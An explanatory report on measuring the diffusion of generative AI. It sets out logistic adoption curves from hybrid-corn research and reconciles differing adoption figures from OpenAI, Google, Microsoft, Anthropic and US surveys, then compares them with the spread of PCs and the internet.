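# Measuring how fast AI is spreading through economies and institutions

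## What technology diffusion is and what can be counted

At the end of 2025, good surveys that counted different things put the adoption of AI for work in the United States at 18, 41, 54 and 78 percent. Allen (2026) compares these figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff note.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology over time through a population of people, firms or countries, including how much each adopter uses it. Research on diffusion took shape in the 1940s with studies of how farmers adopted new seed. Economists and sociologists have since applied the same ideas to telephones, computers and now generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produce text, code, images or other content on request. Inventions do not always spread. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) that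 users often have to learn new skills first, and businesses may have to reorganise their operations.

### From invention to integration

The date a technology "arrived" depends on which of several stages is counted. Invention is when someone shows that the technology works, and public release is when outsiders can first obtain it. First use and regular use follow, and can be years apart. Integration is the extent to which an organisation has arranged its regular work around the technology, beyond individual staff using it.

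The gap between discovering that something works and adopting it widely can be very long. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the field's standard textbook, describes how the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships in 1601. They stayed healthy, while scurvy killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three. The British Navy did not adopt citrus for its crews until 1795.

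Hybrid corn, the most closely studied case, spread faster. In 1918 the plant breeder Donald Jones proposed a practical way to produce the seed, and Iowa farmers adopted the seed in large numbers in the second half of the 1930s. Rogers reports that the typical farmer in two Iowa communities first tried hybrid seed on about one acre and took another three or four years to plant all his corn with it.

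Generative AI went through the early steps quickly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People could try ChatGPT in a minute for free. A farmer who planted an acre of hybrid corn had to pay for seed and wait a season for the result, so his first use was better evidence of commitment than a first question to a chatbot.

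Rogers reserves the word "adoption" for a decision to "make full use" of an innovation, whereas surveys of AI use a much looser definition, often a single use within some recent period. For these surveys, an adoption rate is the share of a stated population that meets a stated definition of use in a stated period. This rate is a level, whereas Rogers uses "rate of adoption" for a speed, which causes some confusion between the two literatures. The share can fall, because people abandon technologies that disappoint them or that something better replaces. A count of everyone who has ever tried a product does not reflect those departures.

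The extensive margin is how many people or firms use a technology, and the intensive margin is how much they use it. If everyone in a ten-person office uses AI for five minutes a week, the office has an adoption rate of 100 percent and 50 minutes of weekly use. A second ten-person office where everyone uses AI for forty hours a week has the same adoption rate but 400 hours of weekly use. In a third, two of the ten people use AI for forty hours a week and the others never use it. Its adoption rate is only 20 percent, but its 80 hours of weekly use are far more than the first office's. Industries and countries, like these offices, can rank differently by adoption rate than by amount of use.

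### The S-shaped curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as few non-adopters remain. The cumulative share of adopters, plotted against time, forms a stretched S. Rogers divides adopters, from earliest to latest, into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Even when a technology spreads quickly, some people can adopt it years before others. Ryan and Gross found in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that hybrid corn reached practically every Iowa farmer in little more than ten years, although some farmers were using it a decade before others.

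The economist Zvi Griliches gave the curve its usual mathematical form in diffusion research. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, collected the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed for 31 US states, year by year, and fitted a logistic function to each state. In current notation the function is

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

where s(t) is the share that has adopted by time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The speed is r, and a larger r makes a steeper curve. The midpoint t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and it is also the moment of fastest growth. At any time the share grows at the rate r × s × (1 − s/K), so growth depends both on how many have already adopted and on how much room is left. The climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years.

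For Iowa, Griliches estimated a ceiling of 1.00 (all the state's corn acreage) and a speed of 1.02 per year, and his figures imply a midpoint about 2.2 years before 1940. For 1935, t − t0 is therefore −2.8 years. Multiplying by −1.02 gives about 2.9, the exponential of 2.9 is about 18, and 1/(1 + 18) is roughly 5 percent. The same calculation for 1940 gives 90 percent. The recorded shares were 6 percent in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940. Alabama had a ceiling of 0.80 and a speed of 0.51. At that speed, adoption took between eight and nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, compared with a little over four in Iowa.

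Alabama also started about twelve years later. Griliches warned against blaming its farmers for the delay, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region and had no satisfactory ones for the South before the mid-1940s. A low adoption figure can mean that people have rejected a technology or that nobody has yet offered them a version that suits their needs.

The corn data also contain both margins. Rogers puts adoption at 40 percent of farmers in the two Iowa communities by 1936, while Griliches's fitted curve for the whole state gives about 14 percent of acreage for that year. The comparison is rough because two communities may not represent the whole state, but one would expect a gap in this direction. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, noted that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrids at the first attempt. Fink and colleagues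 treat the acreage series as a measure of the extensive margin, which is right if the population is acres. If the population is farmers, the series combines how many adopted hybrids with how much of their corn acreage each planted with them.

There is less agreement on why the curve has this shape. One explanation is that people imitate earlier buyers. Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) includes imitation in a model of product adoption and tests it on eleven household products. In the model, the chance that someone who has not yet bought will do so in the next short period is p + qF, where F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product. The p term represents buying on one's own initiative, and q represents the influence of earlier buyers. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic curve, with q as its speed. The model covers only first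 purchases, so it leaves out the intensive margin.

Griliches favored profit as the explanation for the spread of hybrid corn. Seed companies entered the densest corn markets first, and farmers switched faster where hybrids added more bushels per acre. The economic historian Richard Sutch disputes this for the early years. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, he argues that hybrids had no unambiguous economic advantage in 1936, and that a promotional campaign by the US Department of Agriculture better explains who adopted before 1937. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still held a stake in it. Both explanations are consistent with the same S-shaped adoption curve, so a good fit to the curve describes the pace of diffusion but doesn't identify its cause.

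Griliches called the logistic curve a "summary device", somewhat more sophisticated than an average. He found each ceiling by trying values of K on special graph paper until the points lay roughly on a straight line, which works when adoption is close to its ceiling. Early in the process, many different ceilings fit about equally well, which is a serious problem for forecasting AI adoption. He also noted that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic, so a national curve can be irregular even if each industry follows an S-curve. Work by Diego Comin and colleagues, which Fink and colleagues review, found that the logistic pattern typically does not hold when researchers measure how intensively each country uses a technology.

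AI also fits the curve less well if it is a general-purpose technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses three criteria for such a technology: wide adoption, abundant follow-on innovation and continuing improvement in the technology itself. It compares the light bulb with the electric dynamo. Light bulbs raised productivity as workplaces installed them, and the extra growth ended once the market was full. The dynamo kept improving, and it also let factory owners abandon the belts that carried power from a central engine and lay out their buildings differently. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI meets the three criteria.

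The ceiling on adoption moves for such a technology. Griliches saw this on a small scale when better hybrids raised the share of land worth planting with them. What people call AI also changes. Someone who told a survey in 2023 that they used generative AI, and who gives the same answer today, may now be using a far more capable system for quite different work, but that change does not affect the adoption rate.

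### Four questions to ask of an adoption figure

Most confusion about AI adoption clears up once readers know who is in the denominator, what counts as use, what period the figure covers, and who answered the survey.

The choice of denominator alone can double an adoption rate. If 20 million workers use AI at work in a country of 100 million people, including 75 million adults and 50 million workers, the adoption rate is 20 percent of the population, 27 percent of adults or 40 percent of workers. An analyst who measures the share of firms instead must decide whether a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank with fifty thousand.

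Definitions of use vary just as widely. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, asks people whether they use generative AI for their job. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty gives executives a list of technologies that includes robotics and autonomous vehicles. A company that uses a warehouse robot but no generative AI can therefore count as an AI adopter in the Atlanta survey, even though its staff would all answer no in the RPS.

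The period a survey asks about matters most for people who use AI occasionally. Allen reports that in the November 2025 RPS, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their job at all, 35.2 percent had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day of that week. Each of these is a defensible adoption rate, so a headline writer can accurately quote a high or low number from the same survey.

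Survey results also depend on who answers. Employees know what they do themselves but may know little about the software used elsewhere in the company. Managers see the official systems but can miss tools that staff use without permission. At the end of 2025, about one in ten respondents to the Census Bureau's survey of businesses did not know whether their firm used AI. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, though nobody has measured how much this distorts the results.

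The 41 percent figure is more useful when stated with all four answers. In November 2025, about 41 percent of the US workforce aged 18 to 64 said, in an online survey they answered for themselves, that they used generative AI for their job.

### What can be counted, and why the timing matters

The most familiar measures count users. AI companies publish numbers of active users, meaning accounts or people that used a product at least once in a given day, week or month. Researchers can estimate the share of a population that uses AI from household surveys and telemetry, the usage data that devices or software record automatically. They can compare these shares with those for electricity, the telephone or the internet if they measure from equivalent starting points and define use in the same way.

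Measures of the intensive margin add to user counts by tracking how often people use AI, for how many hours, for which tasks, and how many tokens they consume. A token is the unit of text that AI models read and write and that providers bill by, equal to about three quarters of an English word. Business surveys count the firms that use AI, but a firm that answers yes could be using it to almost any extent. Measuring how far firms and public bodies have built AI into their work is harder and requires evidence of changed procedures, staff training and spending.

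Data on productivity and employment come last in the chain because they record possible effects of diffusion. Economists often combine them with exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Exposure scores don't measure diffusion, since an occupation can score high even when hardly anyone in it uses AI.

Governments need to know how far along the curve they are because the time they have to act depends on it. On a logistic path, adoption takes about 2.2/r years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half. That was roughly two years for hybrid corn in Iowa and more than four in Alabama, and a retraining programme or a new statute can easily take longer than two years to prepare. Statistics also arrive late. Allen's comparison of figures for the end of 2025 appeared in April 2026. New technologies now tend to reach countries sooner. Fink and colleagues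 put the average adoption lag at 15 years since 2000, compared with 50 before 1950. Hybrid corn reached the richer farming areas first and was most profitable there, and Griliches warned that such innovations could widen regional income gaps. A ministry that mistakes first use for integration may pay for adjustment to a change that has barely begun. If it counts only the firms that use AI, it may miss heavy use by a few large employers until the effects show up in their hiring.

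## Counting AI users and their share of the population

In February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS used web-traffic data to estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in January, two months after its release, and newspapers called it the fastest-growing consumer app in history. The research group Epoch AI, in *After the ChatGPT Moment*, found only two plausible exceptions to that claim, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads.

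By UBS's count, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. About 13 million people visited the site on an average day that month. ChatGPT did not pass 100 million weekly users until about a year after its release, according to *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). The date when it reached 100 million users therefore differs by some ten months, depending on whether monthly or weekly users are counted.

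### The latest counts from OpenAI and Google

In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese news site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February the company had reported 900 million weekly users, over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. If the December total includes business users, paying users grew from about 59 million to 100 million, which is less than the doubling suggested by a comparison with individual subscribers alone. The share of weekly users who pay rose from 4 percent in April 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures of 20 million out of 500 million, to about 8 percent in December 2026.

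Even one company's user figures can be hard to compare. OpenAI missed an internal target of a billion users by the end of 2025, 문 reports. On 31 July 2026 it announced that "our models now reach more than one billion active users". The statement, carried by CTV News, gave no period for counting active users and did not refer to ChatGPT alone. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put weekly users at 1.2 billion. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), described this as a gain of 200 million in two months, which would put the weekly count at a billion around the start of September. Either weekly use barely grew over the summer, or the July announcement used a broader definition of active users.

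Google reports Gemini's users by the month. On 28 October 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, points out that the earnings release called them "users" and only the accompanying slides specified monthly active users. Alphabet gave no daily figure. ChatGPT's lead is wider than the difference between its 1.2 billion users and Gemini's one billion, because the ChatGPT figure is weekly and its monthly total must be larger.

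Both companies choose which numbers to publish and when. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in July 2026, which gives it another reason to show investors a growing user base. The counts may be accurate, but outsiders can't audit them.

### Active users, accounts and people

The number of active users depends heavily on whether a company counts by the day, the week or the month. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot in a month. Ten use it every day, thirty use it once a week and sixty use it once a month, with their visits spread evenly across the calendar. The chatbot then has, on average, about 16 daily active users and 54 weekly active users, but 100 monthly active users. Epoch AI used a daily count of 160 million and a weekly count of 500 million for ChatGPT in the spring of 2025.

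The definition also doesn't specify what counts as using the product. A company could count everyone who opens the app or only those who send a message. Redesigning the app can then change the count even if people's habits stay the same.

Companies mostly count accounts, which can overcount or undercount the people using a service. Someone with one ChatGPT login for work and another for home counts twice, and so may someone who uses the service on two devices without logging in. A family that shares one subscription counts once. No company has published enough to show whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger.

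Adding products together creates another problem, because many people use more than one. The number of people who use ChatGPT or Gemini is

ChatGPT users + Gemini users − people who use both

and neither company publishes the last term. Even if every account belonged to a different person, 1.2 billion and one billion could add up to anything from 1.2 billion people, with every Gemini user also on ChatGPT, to 2.2 billion, with no overlap at all. In 2023 ChatGPT's own count was a tolerable stand-in for all chatbot users. It no longer is. Comscore, a company that measures online audiences, estimated that ChatGPT's share of prompts sent to seven assistants in the United States fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. Rijo notes that Comscore disclosed neither its panel sizes nor its margins of error.

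Users of AI built into other software are even harder to count. Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries with generated text, had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* (2026). Many of them surely use the Gemini app too. Google also places AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, so people can read generated text without asking for it. Whether they are AI users depends on the definition, and counting them would add a large share of everyone who searches the web.

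Other companies also build AI models into their own products through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. A customer who gets help from an airline's chatbot may be using an OpenAI model without being included in OpenAI's user count. Early in 2026 OpenAI was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its APIs, and by October Google was processing nearly 32 billion. Token volumes cannot be converted into numbers of users, because one automated process can use more tokens in an hour than a casual user does in a year.

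### Why a count needs a denominator

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that tracks internet access, estimated that 5.3 billion people were online in 2022. ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its launch, which was about 2 percent of that number. Its 1.2 billion weekly users today would be about a fifth of the roughly six billion people now online, if each account were one person. Its share of the people who can readily use it is higher, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China.

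Shares for a single country are more useful to a government, but companies rarely publish user counts by country. Epoch AI estimated the share for the United States by multiplying ChatGPT's 160 million daily users in March 2025 by the American share of visits to the website (15.7 percent), then dividing by a population of 340 million to get 7.4 percent. The calculation assumes that Americans make up the same share of users as of visits. If the average American user visits more often than users elsewhere, the true figure is lower.

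### Microsoft's estimate for 147 economies

Microsoft publishes the broadest set of population shares, measured as the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Misra and colleagues describe the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion: A Population-Normalized Metric for Tracking Global AI Usage* (2025), and Our World in Data summarizes it in plain language in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

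The estimate starts with telemetry from Windows desktops and tablets. Microsoft counts someone as an AI user after a single visit to any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in a month, to limit the influence of people who hardly use their machines.

Windows users don't represent the whole population, so Microsoft then scales the numbers up. For each country, it adjusts for how common desktops and tablets are, how much internet use happens on phones, and how many Windows users share their data with the company. It also accounts for the share of people who are online and the size of the working-age population.

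A simplified example with invented numbers shows why these corrections matter. Suppose a country has 10 million working-age people, 6 million of them online, and 25 percent of the Windows users Microsoft observes there visited an AI tool. Applying that rate to everyone would give 2.5 million users, which is too many because 4 million people have no internet access. Applying it only to people who are online gives 1.5 million, or 15 percent of the working-age population. If half of the people online have only a phone, and 15 percent of that half use AI, the total falls to 1.2 million, or 12 percent. Microsoft observes the 25 percent directly but has to estimate AI use on phones, which matter most in poorer countries, where fewer people own a computer.

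Microsoft assigns a regional average to countries with too little data for their own estimate. The figure for such a country cannot show whether AI use there is higher or lower than in neighbouring countries, and a successful national training programme would not change it. Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that these are among the countries where DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, has its strongest following. ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China, is not on the list of 19 tools.

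The table gives Microsoft's results for the past year as percentages of the working-age population. The late 2025 row comes from the same report, and the next row comes from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Microsoft released the second-quarter figures in September 2026 in a report on 147 economies, which MediaPost covered in *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

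| Period | World | Global North | Global South | North–South gap (points) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 33.0 |

The top row covers six months, and the other rows cover three. Because a single visit is enough to count someone as a user, occasional users had more time to be counted in 2025, and growth since then may be a little faster than the table shows.

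The 17.8 percent figure is probably too low. About 5.3 billion people worldwide are aged 15 to 64, so 17.8 percent of them is roughly 940 million. OpenAI alone reported more than 900 million weekly users in the same quarter, and Google had just reported more than 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app. Those people, along with everyone who used only a Chinese chatbot, fit into 940 million only if the overlap between products is very large, or if many accounts are duplicates or belong to people outside the age range. All of these probably contribute, but their combined effect would have to be large to explain the gap.

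The estimates are more useful for comparing countries, although errors in the phone correction also affect rankings. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in early 2026, at 70.1 percent, and Singapore ranked second in late 2025, at 60.9 percent. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, ranked only 24th in late 2025 and 21st a quarter later.

South Korea had the largest increase in AI use in late 2025, from about 26 percent of the population to over 30 percent. Microsoft credits government policy, a fashion for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and improvements in the models' Korean. On a benchmark made from the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The language explanation resembles Griliches's finding that Alabama farmers adopted hybrid corn late because nobody had bred a suitable variety.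 But all three changes came within months of each other, so the national total doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Claude use per person, and its relation to income

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares countries by how much they use its product. Its index is

(country's share of Claude use) ÷ (country's share of the working-age population)

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of working-age people. A country with 1 percent of the people and 2 percent of the use has an index of 2. The report uses a sample of one million conversations on Claude's website and apps in August 2025. Singapore scored 4.6. India scored 0.27 because its working-age population is so large, even though its total use was second only to that of the United States.

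Microsoft's measure counts people, whereas Anthropic's index counts conversations, so the index reflects both how many people use Claude and how much each of them uses it. A small group of programmers who use Claude all day can raise their country's score. Scores are also purely relative, so they would not change if every country doubled its use of Claude. The index can therefore show how unevenly use is distributed, but not how fast it is growing. It also covers only Claude, which may be unusually popular in some countries for reasons that have little to do with AI in general.

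Income accounts for much of the variation in countries' index scores. Anthropic found that a 1 percent higher GDP per person goes with a 0.7 percent higher score. On that relationship, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person, and a country ten times as rich about five times as much. This is a correlation, and Anthropic notes that richer countries also tend to have better internet connections and more office work. Among US states, a 1 percent higher GDP per person goes with a 1.8 percent higher score, but income accounts for less of the variation. Utah scored 3.78 and the District of Columbia 3.82, both ahead of California.

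### Gaps between rich and poor countries

Microsoft describes the divide between the Global North and South as widening. The gap grew from 10.6 percentage points in late 2025 to 12.6 in mid-2026, but the ratio of the North's rate to the South's hardly moved, from about 1.75 to 1.78. If the South were following the same S-curve a few years behind, the gap in points would widen for a while and then close as the North levelled off, whereas it would persist if the South had a lower ceiling. Data from so early in the process cannot distinguish these cases, for the same reason that Griliches's ceilings were hard to estimate before adoption had slowed.

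Limited internet access is one reason to expect a lower ceiling on AI adoption, at least for now. A country's adoption rate equals the share of people who are online multiplied by the share of those people who use AI. Suppose 30 percent of internet users adopt AI in each of two countries. If 95 percent of people are online in one and 40 percent in the other, the national rates are 28.5 and 12 percent. Some 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026. The region has nearly 1.5 billion people, or 18 percent of the world's population, so about three in five are offline. Until more people there get online, the region's AI adoption rate cannot go much above 40 percent.

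The gap also appears to be wider for heavier and more advanced use. Singapore's score on Anthropic's index is 17 times India's, while Microsoft's rate for the whole North is less than twice that for the South. Much of that contrast arises because the Anthropic figure compares two extreme countries and covers only one product, while the Microsoft figure compares broad averages. But the World Bank reports a similar pattern among businesses: 23 percent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and the difference is larger for advanced applications. A government that tracks only the share of people who have tried AI could conclude that its country is catching up when most of its users still do very little with it.

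### Asking people directly

Surveys avoid counting people with several accounts more than once, since each respondent is one person and can report using several products on any device. The most detailed regular source for the United States is the RPS. Economists have run it since 2020 and added questions about generative AI in August 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (2026). They modelled it on the Current Population Survey, the official monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. The two surveys share core questions, timing and structure, according to the Project on Workforce's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home* (2024), so the researchers can check their sample's employment and earnings against government figures.

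People with a job are asked whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job. People without a job are asked only whether they use it. Anyone who answers yes to any of these questions counts as a user. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) publish the results in three series: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

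| RPS adoption rate (percent) | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, adults aged 18–64 | 44.6 | 51.9 | 61.8 |
| For work, employed adults aged 18–64 | 33.3 | 35.1 | 45.2 |
| Outside work, adults aged 18–64 | 36.0 | 45.9 | 54.8 |

The rate of AI use at work covers only people with jobs. The rates for overall use and for use outside work both cover adults whether or not they have jobs, so one can be subtracted from the other. In the second quarter of 2026, 61.8 percent of adults used generative AI for some purpose and 54.8 percent used it outside work, so 7 percent used it only for their job, down from 8.6 percent in 2024. Most Americans who use AI at work now also use it outside work.

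Small changes from one quarter to the next may be due to chance. The rate of AI use for work fell from 33.3 to 31.0 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, then rose in every later quarter. Some workers may have lost interest for a few months, but the drop is at least as likely to come from chance differences between the two samples. The rise of about 14 points over the following year and a half is much too large and steady to be due to chance.

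Other American surveys give broadly similar levels. In a Verasight poll of US adults from 22 December 2025 to 6 January 2026, 64 percent had used AI tools at least once in the previous month (*Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, Verasight, 2026). The RPS rate was 55.9 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 57.9 percent in the next. Verasight's figure is higher even though its poll included people over 64, who tend to use new technology less. Its broader phrase "AI tools" may explain part of the difference.

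### Why the RPS finds so many more users than Microsoft

The RPS estimates the US adoption rate for the second quarter of 2026 at 61.8 percent, and Microsoft estimates it at 33.0 percent. In a working-age population of more than 200 million, the difference is about 60 million people.

Age differences explain little of the gap between the Microsoft and RPS rates. Microsoft includes people aged 15 to 17 and the RPS does not, but they are only about 6 percent of the combined group. Even if none of them used AI, adding them to the RPS would lower its rate only to about 58 percent.

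The time period explains somewhat more. The main RPS questions ask whether people use generative AI without specifying when, so someone who last opened ChatGPT months ago may still say yes. The survey also asks about the previous week. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work* that 28.7 percent of adults in the third quarter of 2024 had used generative AI outside work in the previous week, compared with 36.0 percent who said they used it at all. If the same proportion held in 2026, about 49 percent of adults would be weekly users for any purpose, still far above Microsoft's figure, which covers a full quarter and so should be higher than a weekly one.

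Most of the difference must therefore come from what each method can detect. Microsoft directly observes Windows machines whose users share data. Many Americans use iPhones and Macs, and some employers switch off data sharing on office computers. If those people use AI more than the average Windows user, as seems plausible for Mac owners, scaling up from Windows will miss part of their use. Microsoft counts visits to 19 named tools, whereas a survey respondent may be thinking of the AI features in a search engine, a word processor or a messaging app.

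The RPS may instead overstate AI use, because it is conducted online and reaches only people comfortable enough with computers to fill in questionnaires. Researchers can weight the sample to match the country by age, education and other known traits, but this won't remove the bias if people who take online surveys are more likely to use AI than others of the same age and education. Verasight also surveys people online and may share this bias, so its agreement with the RPS is weaker support than it seems.

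The true US figure probably lies between the RPS and Microsoft estimates and nearer to the RPS, which makes the RPS the better guide to the level of US use. The worldwide comparison with OpenAI's and Google's own counts, which does not depend on surveys, also suggests that Microsoft's levels are too low. Microsoft's estimates cover many countries that have no comparable survey, but they are more reliable for the direction of change than for the level of use.

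Official household surveys deal with some of these problems by including people who are not regular internet users. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates one each year in every member state. In 2025 it found that 32.7 percent of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI tools in the previous three months. About 25 percent had used them for private purposes and 15 percent for work. The three-month limit and the inclusion of people up to 74 both make the rate lower than an RPS-style question would, so comparing it with the American 61.8 percent would overstate the gap in AI use. Comparisons between member states are safer because they all use the same definitions. Denmark had the highest rate at 48.4 percent and Romania the lowest at 17.8 percent, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Microsoft finds a smaller ratio between the averages for the Global North and South.

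## Comparing AI with electricity, the telephone, computers and the internet

In *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, a report for a trade association of technology companies, Wagener (2025) calls generative AI "the most rapidly adopted general purpose technology in history". Anthropic (2025) also calls the speed of adoption unprecedented, and estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rates AI reached in two. Both sources have a commercial interest in the claim, but the best evidence for it comes from academic and central-bank economists.

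### The evidence for record speed

The US Census Bureau began asking Americans about computers in October 1984, in a supplement to the Current Population Survey that asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. It added a question about the internet in 2001. Forty years after the 1984 supplement, the RPS asked workers whether they used generative AI for their job. David Deming, one of the three economists behind the RPS questions, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the match was deliberate.

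The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) compares the adoption of PCs, the internet and generative AI by years since the first mass-market product. It counts from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2024, a little under two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. About 20 percent used the internet after two years, and about 20 percent used PCs after three, the earliest year with data. The internet took about five years to reach 40 percent, and PCs took about twelve.

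Most of AI's lead over PCs came from use outside work. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) combined the August and November surveys in their full working paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, and found that 27 percent of workers used AI for their job, compared with 25 percent who used computers for theirs in 1984. Outside work, the rates were 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for PCs. Question wording may explain a little of that gap, because the Census Bureau asked about using a computer at home, while the RPS asks about using AI anywhere outside the job.

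Early users of AI at work were much like early users of computers at work. Workers with degrees were about twice as likely as others to use either technology, and workers under 50 were more likely to do so than older ones. The exception was that men led in AI use by 7.5 percentage points, whereas women had led in early computer use by 6 points, largely because most secretaries were women.

Bick, Blandin and Deming later concluded that they had undercounted AI users. Their survey used to ask first whether people had heard of generative AI, and it skipped the other AI questions for those who said no. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some respondents to a version that asked about use first. They report in the appendix to the 2026 version of their paper that 88.4 percent of this group had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6 percent under the old order. Some people may have said no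 under the old order because they guessed it would shorten the questionnaire. The correction raised the 2024 rates by five to six points, which is why the current RPS series starts at 44.6 percent instead of 39.4. It also puts AI ahead of PCs at work, with 33 percent using AI after two years, compared with 25 percent using PCs after three.

The figure for the internet after two years is less comparable. The Census Bureau series that Bick and colleagues use begins in 2001, so for 1997 they rely on an International Telecommunication Union estimate that covers people of all ages. Including children and pensioners lowers the estimate. Americans aged 18 to 64 were a little over 60 percent of the population in 1997. Even under the extreme assumption that nobody else was online, 20 percent of the population would have been about 33 percent of working-age adults, which is still below the figure for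 AI.

Epoch AI used a chart of the share of US households that had various technologies, from electricity to the internet. Electricity took around four decades to go from almost no households to 70 percent of them, and the telephone took about six. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the times that different technologies took to reach 70 percent, and the line falls from about 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. Extending the trends to 2022, the year ChatGPT launched, gives a forecast that a new technology would reach 10 percent of households after about 8 years, 30 percent after 10.5, 50 percent after 12 and 70 percent after 13.

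ChatGPT was far ahead of that schedule. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent of Americans used it weekly just under two years after its release, and 30 percent about six months later. The 30 percent looks too high, because applying the American share of website visits to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 gives only 23 percent of the US population. Even 23 percent in two and a half years is several times faster than the trend. The trend also doesn't explain such a quick start, because the time technologies took to reach their first 10 percent of households hardly changed over the century, and only their spread beyond that point sped up.

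### Choosing a start date

Bick and colleagues chose their launch dates partly by asking ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that the PC's launch could be dated to 1977, when the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 went on sale. The 25 percent of workers who used computers in 1984 would then reflect seven years of diffusion rather than three, or nine years if the count started in 1975 with the Altair, a kit that hobbyists assembled themselves.

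AI also has earlier possible start dates. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and its much larger successor, GPT-3, in 2020. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) count from what they consider each technology's first usable product: the PCs of 1977, the commercial internet of 1995 and GPT-2. The table compares the two sets of dates using their shares of US workers.

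| Technology | Share of workers using it for their job | Years since first mass-market product | Years since first usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 45% in 2026 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 | 6 |
| PCs | 46% in 1993 | 12 | 16 |

Counting from the release of ChatGPT, AI adoption is well ahead of internet adoption at the same age. It is about level counting from GPT-3 and slightly behind counting from GPT-2. PCs come last in all three comparisons.

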